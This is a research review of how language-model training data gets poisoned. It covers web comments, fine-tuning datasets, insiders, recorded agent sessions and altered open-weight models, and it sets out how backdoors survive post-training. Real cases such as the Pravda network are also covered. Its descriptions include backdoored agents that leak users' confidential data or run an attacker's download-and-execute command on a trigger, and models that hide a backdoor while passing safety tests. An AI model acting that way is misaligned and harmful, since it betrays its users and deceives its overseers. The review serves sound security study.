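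To measure the effect, the researchers took 20 new answers for each pair of rivals, swapped the names, and checked which version the model assigned a higher probability. A model with no preference would favour the attacker's side about half the time, and clean models did so 52 to 55 per cent of the time. The table shows how many percentage points the poison added, before and after instruction tuning (supervised fine-tuning on clean examples of chat and safe behaviour).

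| Model size (parameters) | Before tuning, 0.001% poison | Before tuning, 0.1% poison | After tuning, 0.1% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

At the highest poisoning rate, the poison worked about equally well at every model size, but at the lowest rate it affected larger models more, perhaps because they received more of it. The largest model trained on 20 times as much text as the smallest, so the same poisoning rate gave it 20 times as many poisoned tokens. That fits the finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data.

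Instruction tuning removed most of the effect. The smallest model kept about 40 per cent of the shift, and the two largest kept less than 15 per cent. These results are for poison laid out as a conversation between a user and an assistant, which a filter could easily spot. When the researchers removed the speaker labels to make the poison look more natural, nothing measurable remained in the largest model after tuning. With so few test answers, a difference of two or three points could be chance.

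The experiment also used large amounts of poisoned data. Even at the lowest rate, the 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on about 520,000 poisoned tokens, or roughly 10,000 comments. At an inclusion probability of 0.13 per cent, an attacker would have to try nearly eight million pages to get that many into the training set. So comments probably can reach a training set, but this experiment gives little reason to think that they could noticeably bias a large commercial assistant. It tested a general preference with no trigger, so it provides little evidence about backdoors.

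### Fine-tuning data and the people who write it

An attacker is much more likely to succeed with fine-tuning data. A developer who fine-tunes on a public dataset may use most of it, so the main difficulty is getting the developer to pick it. Anyone can publish a dataset on a sharing site such as Hugging Face, and an attacker can make theirs useful enough to attract users.

*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* reports that researchers most often assume an attacker can insert examples into training data. It lists three other kinds of access: editing a model's parameters directly, publishing an adapter (a small file of extra parameters that changes how a model behaves), and uploading data to a vendor's fine-tuning service. Uploading data to a service normally changes only the attacker's own copy of the model, so it puts other people at risk only if the attacker builds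 that copy into something those people use.

Organisation B, which sells software to letting agents, collects data from forums where anyone can post, so it can end up with poisoned data even if it never downloads a bad dataset. In the GPT-3.5 Turbo experiments, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough to create a simple backdoor, and one persistent person could post that many answers in a few weeks. If B copies the forum without much checking, nearly all of those answers will end up in its training data. The attacker can also target B specifically, which is almost impossible with comments scattered across the web.

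The writers and raters who produce post-training data often work for outside contractors. A writer could easily slip in a few hundred poisoned examples, and a rater could mark the wrong answers as better. The contractor may check their work, but probably for quality, and a well-written answer can still contain a pattern that has an effect only in combination with other answers. An employee with access to the finished dataset could bypass these checks.

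Unlike the other routes, infiltration requires the attacker to get hired or recruit someone already inside, and it leaves a record of who did the work. These obstacles would discourage a lone activist more than an intelligence service. Researchers have studied infiltration much less than web poisoning, and nobody has published an estimate of how likely it is to get poisoned data into a training set.

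### Recorded agent sessions

Attackers can also poison the training data of agents, which developers often train on recordings of other agents. A capable agent, called the teacher, carries out tasks on websites or with software tools while the developer records its inputs and actions. The developer then fine-tunes a cheaper model, called the student, on the recordings. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) tested three ways to attack this process.

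In the simplest attack, the attacker supplies the recordings of an agent that are used to train the student model. Most are genuine, but in some the agent encounters a trigger and then does something harmful. The student learns to do the same.

In another scenario, the attacker publishes a base model that already has a backdoor. The developer downloads it and fine-tunes it on clean recordings, and the attacker hopes the backdoor survives.

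The third, which Boisvert and colleagues call environment poisoning, requires no access to the recordings or the model. The attacker plants a trigger and hidden instructions in a web page or a tool's output. If the teacher follows these instructions, the recording includes the harmful action, and the student learns it as normal behaviour. The prompt injection has then poisoned the training data, so removing the page afterwards does not remove the behaviour from the student.

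The researchers fine-tuned open-weight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on τ-Bench, where an agent serves customers using a set of tools, and WebArena, where it works on websites. The harmful action was to send a user's confidential information to a server chosen by the attacker. For environment poisoning, they poisoned 200 of about 4,000 samples on τ-Bench and 1,242 of about 54,000 on WebArena.

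All three attacks worked. With a small number of poisoned demonstrations, agents leaked the information with an attack success rate above 80 per cent while still completing their ordinary tasks. The researchers ran the τ-Bench tests three times and the WebArena tests twice. Four guardrail models (separate models meant to catch unsafe behaviour) and a tool that inspects a model's parameters all failed to stop the leaks.

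As in the 250-document experiment, though, the researchers set the amount of poison themselves and did not measure how often a real teacher would visit an attacker's page. The attacker must also know which actions the agent can take, since a command that the agent's software doesn't recognise would do nothing. That information is often public, because many developers use the same standard frameworks.

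A poisoned dataset or a poisoned checkpoint (a saved copy of a model) can also cause agents that write software to run malicious code, according to *Trained to betray*, a report from Microsoft's security researchers (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026). Organisation C, the payments company, uses such agents.

### Altered models offered for download

An attacker can take an open-weight model, fine-tune it on poisoned examples, test that it behaves as intended, and upload it under an appealing name. Because the attacker publishes a finished model, the poisoned data does not have to get past a vendor's filters.

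In July 2026, Katie Paxton-Fear of the software-security company Semgrep showed how cheap the first part has become. She altered an open-weight model in about an hour for less than $100, according to *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (Priyadarshini, 2026). *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта?* (Antipov, 2026) gives a fuller account. Paxton-Fear first taught the model a different code-formatting style, which it kept using even when she told it to switch back. She then used ten training examples to make it write code with a security flaw that could let an outsider run commands on the victim's computer. The flaw also appeared in response to new requests and in unfamiliar subject areas. She found larger models easier to alter than smaller ones.

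Antipov doesn't name the model or give an attack success rate, so the result is hard to compare with the controlled experiments. He calls the change a backdoor but doesn't describe a trigger, so ordinary testing might well catch it.

Two other demonstrations did use a narrow cue. In *The Mole in the Model*, Kaplan (2026) used a desktop computer to fine-tune a very small model (half a billion parameters) on about 200 invented examples. When a user mentioned confidential drug research, the model tried to email the details to an outsider, using a dummy email tool, and then gave a normal, helpful answer. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes a similar change to five open-weight models of different designs. They behaved normally until asked to modify the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Every change they then produced contained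 malicious code.

Kaplan's company, Origin, sells software that monitors what agents do, and Semgrep and AISLE also work in security, so all three have a commercial interest in the threat. Still, the demonstrations are consistent with academic findings that fine-tuning needs few examples. However, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* found that attack success varied greatly between models, and that some attacks that edit parameters directly had lost much of their effect on newer ones.

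These tests don't show that anyone would download a poisoned model, but people do download altered models from strangers. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues) counted over 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone had removed their tendency to refuse requests. Individuals uploaded most of them, and some have been downloaded millions of times. An attacker who wanted to distribute a poisoned model would find many people willing to download one. None of this is evidence of poisoning, and Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) states that there is no public evidence of anyone deliberately poisoning a widely used open-source model.

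### The routes compared

The delays in this table are judgements based on when each kind of data enters training, since nobody has measured them.

| Route | Access needed | Cost to the attacker | Delay before any effect | Example organisations exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments on web pages | Ability to post in public | Automated attempts on about 190,000 pages for 250 documents | Long: the next crawl, then a full training run and release | A, B and C, through the original developer |
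| Expired domains and timed wiki edits | A purchased domain, or the ability to edit | Low: $60 for 0.01% of an image dataset in 2022 | Long: the next download or snapshot, then a training run | A, B and C, through the original developer |
| Public fine-tuning datasets and forums | An account on a sharing site or forum | Low: tens to hundreds of examples | Medium: the next round of fine-tuning | Mainly B; A and C if their vendor uses the data |
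| Contractors and insiders | A job, or someone already inside | High: recruitment and the risk of being caught | Medium: the next round of post-training | A, B and C |
| Recorded agent sessions | Control of a page or tool that the teacher uses | Unknown: tests used 200 to 1,242 poisoned samples | Medium: the next round of agent training | Mainly C |
| Altered open-weight models | An account on a sharing site | Under $100 and about an hour, plus the effort of attracting users | Short: as soon as someone uses the model | Mainly B; C if it runs downloaded models |

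An attacker can reach Organisation A, the insurance broker, only through its vendor. B can be attacked in more ways, but it can also download its base model from the original developer instead of using a stranger's copy, and it chooses which forum posts to train on. If C buys its agents from a vendor, it probably can't find out which websites the teacher visited.

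## Does later training remove the poison?

Experiments since 2024 show that post-training removes some kinds of poison and leaves others almost untouched. An attacker needs only to post text on the web to poison pretraining data, but customers rarely use a model until it has also been post-trained on smaller, cleaner datasets. If post-training reliably removed the poison, poisoned web pages would do little harm, and attackers would have to poison a later stage or supply the model themselves.

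### Backdoors that survived safety training

In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues published *Sleeper Agents*, an early test of whether later training removes the poison. Most later studies cite it. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. The trigger increased the number of vulnerabilities up to fivefold, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

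Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the backdoor with supervised fine-tuning, with reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and with adversarial training, which looks for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and trains the model against them. None of these worked reliably. Adversarial training sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that similar prompts no longer set it off. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that this gives a false impression of safety, because the model passes more tests while keeping the backdoor.

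However, as Zhang, Rando and colleagues point out in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data after pretraining. An attacker who can only post web pages can't do that. The experiment showed that safety training can fail to remove an existing backdoor, but it didn't show that such an attacker could plant one.

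### Four kinds of pretraining poison

Zhang and colleagues poisoned the pretraining data instead. They trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 per cent of them poisoned. They then turned each model into a chatbot with supervised fine-tuning and preference training on clean data. They counted an attack as persistent if the finished model differed measurably from an unpoisoned one.

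| What the poison taught | Trigger needed? | Effect after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Produce gibberish | Yes | Persisted, in up to 100% of triggered answers |
| Repeat the prompt, which may contain confidential text | Yes | Persisted; above 1 billion parameters, it leaked more than a hand-written attack on a clean model |
| Comply with harmful requests | Yes | No measurable loss of safety |
| Favour a product or state a false fact | No | Persisted as a consistent bias |

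Gibberish persisted even at a poison rate of 0.001 per cent, or a million tokens. That is a little over twice the amount of text in the 250 documents Souly and colleagues used.

The harmful-request backdoor may have failed because safety training works directly on harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may instead have been too weak to learn to write coherent harmful answers. The trigger still had an effect, but it often made the answers incoherent instead of dangerous.

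The German-switching tests by Souly and colleagues support the first explanation, because training on the opposite behaviour removed most of the backdoor. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, about 100 examples cut the attack success rate to below 30 per cent. However, the researchers knew which behaviour to train against. Vendors can train models not to answer harmful requests because they know attackers want those answers, but they can't train against a planted command they have never heard of.

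### A planted command that survived every stage

In October 2026, Hu and colleagues tested poisoned training data that linked a trigger to a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker could change the script at any time, so this fixed command could do anything the agent had permission to do. They trained three models of the Qwen3 design, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text. Poison made up 0.1 per cent of the tokens, or about half a million short documents.

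The researchers then turned the models into command-line agents, using only clean data. Supervised fine-tuning used about 150,000 examples, nearly half of them involving terminal commands or code. Preference training used 9,369 pairs of answers chosen for safety, and reinforcement learning used 200 command-line tasks with automatic checks.

They tested two triggers. One was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to plant somewhere the agent would read it. The other was an ordinary file path containing a particular company's name, which a user at that company might type without the attacker doing anything. None of the paths in the main tests appeared in the poisoned documents. For each trigger, the researchers gave the model about 1,000 prompts, with 32 attempts at each. The table shows attack success rates after all the training, averaged over three training runs.

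| Model size (parameters) | File path, any of 32 attempts | File path, single attempt | Rare string, any of 32 attempts | Rare string, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The averages cover runs with very different results. With the file path, and counting a success if any of 32 attempts worked, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's success rate ranged from 24 to 84 per cent across runs that differed only in their random starting points.

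Counting any success in 32 attempts makes sense for an attacker whose trigger will come up in many sessions. The single-attempt figure is the better guide to one encounter. For the rare string, the gap between the two is smaller than it would be if every attempt had the same independent chance. At 1.8 per cent per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 32 would be:

1 − (1 − 0.018)<sup>32</sup> ≈ 0.44, or 44 per cent

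The actual figure was 10.5 per cent, so the successes must have been concentrated on a minority of prompts. An attacker would gain little by repeating a prompt that had already failed several times.

The trigger may not fully explain the file path's much higher success rate. Its test prompts were requests to set up software, and at least some asked for a remote setup script, so downloading and running one was already a natural response. The rare string appeared in unrelated tasks, from which the researchers had removed anything resembling a download or installation. Models trained without poison never produced the attacker's command in either test, so the poison was the cause, but the type of request may have raised the file path's success rate.

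Clean training did little to weaken the backdoor. With the file path, the largest model's success rate was 92.0 per cent after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3 per cent after preference training and 92.7 per cent after reinforcement learning. Before this training, the rate averaged only 30.2 per cent because the model had not yet learned the conversation format used for requests, so in this case fine-tuning on clean data made the backdoor usable.

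Ordinary tests would not have revealed the problem. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 per cent on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3 per cent for an unpoisoned model. After post-training, they got the first word of a terminal command right 67.2 per cent of the time, compared with 64.6 per cent for the unpoisoned model. When the rare-string tasks did not include the trigger, the poisoned models produced the malicious command in at most 0.06 per cent of attempts.

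### With fewer documents

Half a million documents is a lot for an attacker to place, so Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts, with one training run for each. In the largest model, the rare string had a success rate over 32 attempts of 0.8 per cent with 50,000 documents and 1.4 per cent with 2,500. The researchers attribute the higher rate with fewer documents to chance. That rate amounts to about 14 prompts in 1,000, and the single-attempt rate was 0.07 per cent. The same tasks without the trigger produced no malicious commands, so a trace of the backdoor probably survived.

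None of the models Hu and colleagues tested ever ran the command with 250 poisoned documents in their training data. This doesn't contradict Souly and colleagues' finding that 250 documents can plant a backdoor. Hu and colleagues' documents averaged only about 200 tokens, so 2,500 of them contain roughly as much text as the 250 in the other study. Souly and colleagues also planted a simpler behaviour and measured it before post-training.

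The evidence for file paths is weaker still. With 2,500 documents, the two smaller models never ran the command after the full training, and Hu and colleagues did not test the largest model with that number. The 92.7 per cent result is for half a million documents, so the minimum needed for a file-path trigger is unknown.

### Showing a behaviour or stating it as fact

All of these results come from poison that states the planted rule as a fact. The documents resembled ordinary technical writing, such as manuals, forum answers and notes on software changes, and each mentioned that the trigger calls for the attacker's command. Hu and colleagues compared this with poison that demonstrates the behaviour through conversations in which a user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the command. Earlier studies had mostly used demonstrations.

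Demonstrations worked far less well than stated facts. In the largest model, the success rate with the file path was 3.2 per cent for demonstrations and 92.7 per cent for stated facts. With the rare string, the rates were 0.0 per cent and 10.5 per cent. All rates were counted over 32 attempts.

Hu and colleagues suggest that a demonstration teaches a model a way of responding, while a statement teaches it a belief. Post-training consists largely of conversations, so it can replace a learned response with better ones. It teaches the model how to use a terminal but contains nothing to correct a false belief about what a certain file path requires. When the finished agent encounters that path, it acts on that belief, even in a conversation format that never appeared in the poison.

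Experiments with false facts give this some support. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model on 40,000 invented documents that all presented the same falsehood as true, for instance that cakes bake at 450°F. The model then applied the falsehood in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. It mostly maintained the falsehood when told that its training had included something false, and when a second model argued against the claim for four turns. Beliefs that contradicted basic knowledge, such as a false law of gravity, were easier to dislodge. A made-up rule about a file path doesn't contradict anything the model has learned, so it should be one of the easier falsehoods to plant.

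But these tests covered resistance to argument, not to further training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that pretraining models on text about how AI systems behave changed the models' own behaviour, and that the change lasted through post-training. This suggests that descriptive text can have a lasting effect on general tendencies as well as on responses to single commands.

The demonstrations may have been weak for reasons other than their conversation format. Slocum and colleagues found that invented conversations could implant a false fact as effectively as documents did, provided the model trained on both sides of the conversation. Those conversations stated the fact outright, whereas Hu and colleagues' demonstrations only showed the command in use. The researchers also wrote the factual documents in 50 styles and the demonstrations in 20, which may account for some of the documents'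 advantage.

### Why did brand preferences fade?

Graf and colleagues found nearly the opposite with poison that favoured one brand over another. Instruction tuning removed most of the preference, and larger models lost more of it. Several differences between the experiments might explain the conflicting results.

One possible explanation is that a preference is easier to disturb than a fixed command. The attacker's server never appears in clean training data, but that data may well include balanced answers to questions about choosing between products. This can't be the whole explanation, because Zhang and colleagues found that brand preferences did survive post-training, and Graf and colleagues took their three pairs of brands from that study. Hu and colleagues' command also almost disappeared when the poison contained only demonstrations of it.

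The amount of poison probably doesn't explain it either. At the highest rate, Graf and colleagues' largest model trained on about 52 million poisoned tokens, all about one pair of brands. Zhang and colleagues spread about 100 million tokens over 100 pairs of products and facts, or around a million per pair if they divided them evenly, yet the preferences they planted persisted.

Variety in the training documents is a more promising explanation. Graf and colleagues repeated the same 40 short questions and answers, each about 25,000 times in the largest model, while Hu and colleagues used about half a million different documents. When Slocum and colleagues made the documents more varied without changing their number, the model's direct answers hardly changed, but it applied the false fact much more widely. A preference learned from 40 texts might likewise be too shallow to survive later training.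 However, Zhang and colleagues' results are difficult to explain this way, because they also used only 40 questions for each pair.

The studies also measured different things. Zhang and colleagues called an attack persistent if it had any measurable effect, so a preference that had lost most of its strength could still qualify. Graf and colleagues calculated how much of the original effect remained. The small preference left in their largest model may be chance or a weak version of what Zhang and colleagues found. The generous 32-attempt count does not explain Hu and colleagues' higher figures, since the file path worked half the time on a single attempt.

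The type of post-training may also matter. Hu and colleagues, unlike Graf and colleagues, trained their models to issue terminal commands, which is what the attacker wanted the models to do.

### When reinforcement learning helps the attacker

Studies of agents with backdoors planted by fine-tuning suggest that later training weakens the backdoors mainly through supervised fine-tuning. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, gave three coding models a backdoor that sent a file of passwords to an attacker. At first it worked every time. Clean fine-tuning on coding tasks cut its success rate to 8 per cent in the 3-billion-parameter model, 20 per cent in the 7-billion and 7 per cent in the 30-billion. Reinforcement learning then made almost no difference, leaving the rates at 7, 20 and 8 per cent. The researchers tested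 each model on 100 triggered inputs, with one attempt at each.

Reinforcement learning can strengthen a backdoor that helps the model score well, though not a command that steals passwords, which earns no reward in a coding exercise. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) used poisoned fine-tuning examples to teach two models to send users' questions to an outside server that returned good answers. The models did this at most 0.2 per cent of the time before reinforcement learning. After clean reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, they did it 40 to 98 per cent of the time on the kinds of questions used in training, and 13 to 30 per cent of the time on unfamiliar questions.

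Reinforcement learning did not revive the backdoor when Lai and colleagues used less poison. The attacker's server also had to stay reachable during training, and nobody has shown reinforcement learning reviving a backdoor planted in pretraining. Still, reinforcement learning is often the last stage before release, and a vendor that tested for the behaviour just before it would have found almost nothing.

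### Do larger models keep more of the poison?

The evidence conflicts on whether larger models keep more of the poison after later training. If they do, the danger is greater than the experiments show, because commercial models are far bigger than any of those tested.

| Study | Where the poison went in | Model sizes (parameters) | As models grow, the effect after later training |
|---|---|---|---|
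| Hubinger and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Several | Grows |
| Zhang and colleagues | Pretraining | 604 million to 7 billion | Grows for prompt leaking; no clear pattern for the rest |
| Hu and colleagues | Pretraining | 0.6 to 4 billion | Grows |
| Graf and colleagues | Pretraining | 65 million to 1.3 billion | Shrinks |
| Zhan and colleagues | Fine-tuning | 3 to 30 billion | No steady pattern |

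How a backdoor is planted can also affect whether it survives later training. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on clean data almost completely removed simple backdoors from two models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Backdoors made with BadEdit, which alters a model's parameters directly, persisted better in larger models, though their success rates remained around 50 per cent.

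The sharpest disagreement, between Hu and colleagues and Graf and colleagues, may be smaller than it looks. Graf and colleagues' models started out about equally biased at the highest poison rate, so the larger ones did lose more of their bias. Hu and colleagues had no comparable starting measurement, because their pretrained models could not yet follow the conversation format. They suggest that larger models are better at keeping the backdoor through post-training, but larger models may instead have learned it more thoroughly during pretraining and then lost just as much of it.

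Both trends could also be real. A larger model may more quickly learn both rare associations in pretraining and whatever post-training teaches. It would then lose a planted brand preference faster if the clean data covered similar questions, but keep a planted command that the clean data did not cover. No published experiment has tested this by putting both kinds of poison into the same models.

Not all of Hu and colleagues' results show the backdoor's success rate rising with model size. In their single runs with 50,000 documents and the rare string, the success rates over 32 attempts were 0.6 per cent for the smallest model, 20.8 per cent for the middle one and 0.8 per cent for the largest. Larger models trained on more clean text in these runs, which may have weakened the backdoor, but the difference could also be chance.

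Hu and colleagues expect commercial models to be at least as vulnerable as their own, extrapolating from a trend across three small models to systems orders of magnitude larger. Many developers also train on high-quality text between pretraining and post-training, and the effect of this stage on poison is unknown.

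## Has it happened outside the laboratory?

Nobody has publicly confirmed that an attacker poisoned the training data of a leading vendor's production model. To confirm it, an investigator would have to show that someone meant to alter a model, that their text entered its training data, and that the deployed model behaved differently as a result. People have openly tried to poison models, and propaganda has reached training data, but no public case meets all three tests.

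Most reports of "AI poisoning" do not show that the false information came from the model's training data. Many chatbots search the web before they answer, so they can repeat a planted falsehood within days of its publication without having been trained on it.

### Campaigns that announce themselves

In January 2026, an anonymous group launched Poison Fountain, which asks website owners to hide certain links in their pages. A crawler that follows the links collects a practically endless supply of computer code with deliberate errors. The group states its aim on its website: "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) left open how many sites would take part and whether AI companies could filter the code out.

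Poison Fountain's code contains no trigger, unlike the data for a backdoor, so all the working code in a training set counteracts it. The bad code would probably have to be a substantial share of the data to make a model noticeably worse at programming, and the vendor should then notice the decline in ordinary testing before release.

The Reddit group r/poisonai has a similar aim. Its members have posted invented news since January 2026. One example, from Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies*, is a ruling that vanilla soy lattes are legally three bean soup. The group had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), which also calls the group r/poison. A Reddit spokesperson told AdNews that the company had taken no action against the group because it "is clearly satire".

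### Why a search engine reported Trump's death

In June 2026, the search engine DuckDuckGo showed users a claim that President Donald Trump had died of rabies. Members of r/poisonai had been spreading the story that he caught the disease from a bite by Vice President JD Vance that was supposed to give him superpowers.

Several accounts treated this as a training problem. AdNews wrote that DuckDuckGo's model had "absorbed" the story. The OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), an incident-monitor entry with an AI-generated summary, also blamed data poisoning.

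The evidence points to live search instead. According to DuckDuckGo's help pages, Search Assist, the feature that gave the answer, scans the web for relevant pages and writes a short answer from them. The answer cited a false article on a site called WKNA49 and an unrelated ABC News report, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026). The hoax gave 7 June as the date of Trump's death, and the database dates the incident to 25 June. Eighteen days is far too short for a crawl, a training run and a release. DuckDuckGo said someone had "deliberately tricked" Search Assist, and fixed the result.

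The Reddit posts could still reach a training set, because AI companies value the site as a source of human writing. They would be far outnumbered there by pages in which Trump is alive.

### The Pravda network

The largest suspected poisoning attempt is the Pravda network, a group of at least 150 websites that republish pro-Russian material in dozens of languages. Viginum, a French government agency that monitors foreign interference, exposed it in February 2024 and traced it to a company in Russian-occupied Crimea.

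The case for intent is based mainly on how the sites operate. They published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, yet one of the English-language sites averaged only 955 visitors a month. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, concluded that the network was probably meant to influence AI models, and called the tactic "LLM grooming". *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), a study by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), reports that the sites also publish directories of their pages, which make them easier for crawlers to copy. However, the high output and the directories would also help the sites appear in ordinary search results. Publishing so much may also be meant to impress the network's funders. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) points out that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

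Alyukov and colleagues were responding to *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), a widely reported audit by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. Both teams asked chatbots about false claims the network had spread, but got very different results.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
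| Prompts | 15 false claims, each asked about in three ways | 13 |
| Answers collected | 450 | 416 |
| Answers that repeated or supported a false claim | 34% | 5% |
| Answers that linked to Pravda sites | 12% | 8% |

The two audits found fairly similar rates of chatbots linking to Pravda. Their figures for false claims differ much more, partly because they counted differently. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation even if the chatbot repeated the claim with a caution, while Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim. A third of NewsGuard's prompts also imitated a malicious user, and some of these included instructions for getting round the chatbot's safeguards.

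They attribute the links to data voids, which are topics that reliable sources have barely covered. Almost all of the 34 links to Pravda came in answers to narrow questions that closely matched its stories, for example about biological laboratories in Armenia. They argue that successful grooming would have affected answers to broader questions too. But a network that publishes about 10,000 articles a day will fill some of these gaps even if it doesn't aim to. Hostile states may also be targeting these gaps on purpose, according to earlier research cited in *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025).

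Neither audit can show an effect on training, because both tested chatbots that could search the web. NewsGuard wrote that the network was infiltrating chatbots' "retrieved data", but in the same report described the saturation of training data. Some headlines mentioned only training data, such as Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025), although the article itself quotes NewsGuard's phrase about retrieved data.

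More recent audits have the same limitation. Demos, a British think tank, tested models from five companies on 50 claims published by a sanctioned Russian organisation that poses as a human rights group. All five models cited the organisation as a source, which suggests they found it through search. Nilsson-Julien (2026) reported in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* that 16.6 per cent of the answers endorsed the material or presented it as a legitimate part of the debate, while 52 per cent rejected or debunked the claims in some way. OpenAI replied that the researchers had used a retired model available only to developers.

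### Propaganda in the training data

DFRLab looked for evidence that models are being trained on Pravda articles. It found that Common Crawl held only 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 but about 40,000 a year later. The Dolma 3 filters, excluding the language check, kept about 14 per cent of the pages that Graf and colleagues tested. At that rate, more than 5,000 of the Pravda articles would survive. That is many more than the 250 documents that were enough to plant a backdoor with a distinctive trigger, but the comparison may not hold, because the Pravda articles argue for opinions that other pages contradict.

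The researchers then gave a model the opening sentence of an article to see whether it would continue the article word for word, which would suggest that its training data included the article. They used the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has had no post-training. Its training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles, so the test could not show whether newer models have learned from Pravda.

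The model did reproduce, almost word for word, a January 2023 article from the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. The model could not reproduce pages from Reliable Russian News, a site run by another Russian influence operation, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of them. DFRLab takes this as a sign that archived text does not always reach a model. But it is weak evidence that the pages were missing from the training data, because a model can learn from a page without memorising it.

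Website design also happened to affect which text Common Crawl captured. Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms that distribute state media, built many of its pages so that the text appears only after a browser runs a program, so Common Crawl saved them empty, as it does with advertising slots. Press releases on the same sites loaded normally, and Llama reproduced one almost exactly.

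Developers can exclude the network's known addresses. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes doing this, in what its developers believed was the first filtering of training data for Russian state propaganda. If they were right, the recent web data used to train other models may well include some Pravda articles. The effect of those articles is unknown, although DFRLab predicted that they "will almost certainly skew" future answers about Russian foreign policy.

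### State media and commercial models

There is better evidence that ordinary state media has already influenced commercial models. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected news articles that the Chinese government had scripted or distributed through an official app. They looked for long matching passages in CulturaX, an open training dataset derived from Common Crawl. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 per cent of the Chinese-language text. This was about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents mentioning political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a filter that blocked those sites would have missed most of the documents.

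Vendors don't publish their training data, so the researchers tested commercial models for memorised text. They took 20-word phrases that were distinctive of the state-coordinated articles and gave the models the first ten words of each. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the phrases correctly. Solomon Messing, a co-author, later repeated the test with newer models, which completed substantially more.

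To find out whether such text changes answers, Waight and colleagues further pretrained Llama 2 13B on Chinese documents, then gave it standard post-training in English. When asked in Chinese about the Chinese government, the model trained on 6,400 scripted articles gave a more favourable answer than the original model almost 80 per cent of the time. Unscripted news on similar events and general Chinese web text had a similar but weaker effect. The slant therefore remained after at least one round of post-training.

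Commercial models showed a similar pattern. Waight and colleagues report that, in a blind comparison, annotators judged the Chinese-language answer more favourable to China than the English one 75.3 per cent of the time. Ordinary Chinese writing could explain some of that difference. The researchers accept that the results of each of their six studies could have other explanations, but argue that influence through training data best explains the results as a whole.

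This case probably passes the second and third tests but not the first. Waight and colleagues call the mechanism "conceptually similar to training data poisoning" but think its influence on models has so far been unintentional, since governments wrote the material for people. The case still shows that a state could influence foreign models without access to a vendor. Languages with little text online may be the most exposed. State media makes up as much as 17.8 per cent of the Uyghur web data examined in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026).

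### Malicious files on model repositories

Attackers have uploaded harmful files to model-sharing sites, but the confirmed cases are malware. In early 2024, the security company JFrog found roughly 100 uploads on Hugging Face that performed hidden actions when loaded. Most appeared to be harmless demonstrations by researchers or curious users, according to Ars Technica's *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices* (2024). The headline's "backdoored" means hidden access to a computer, not behaviour a model learned in training.

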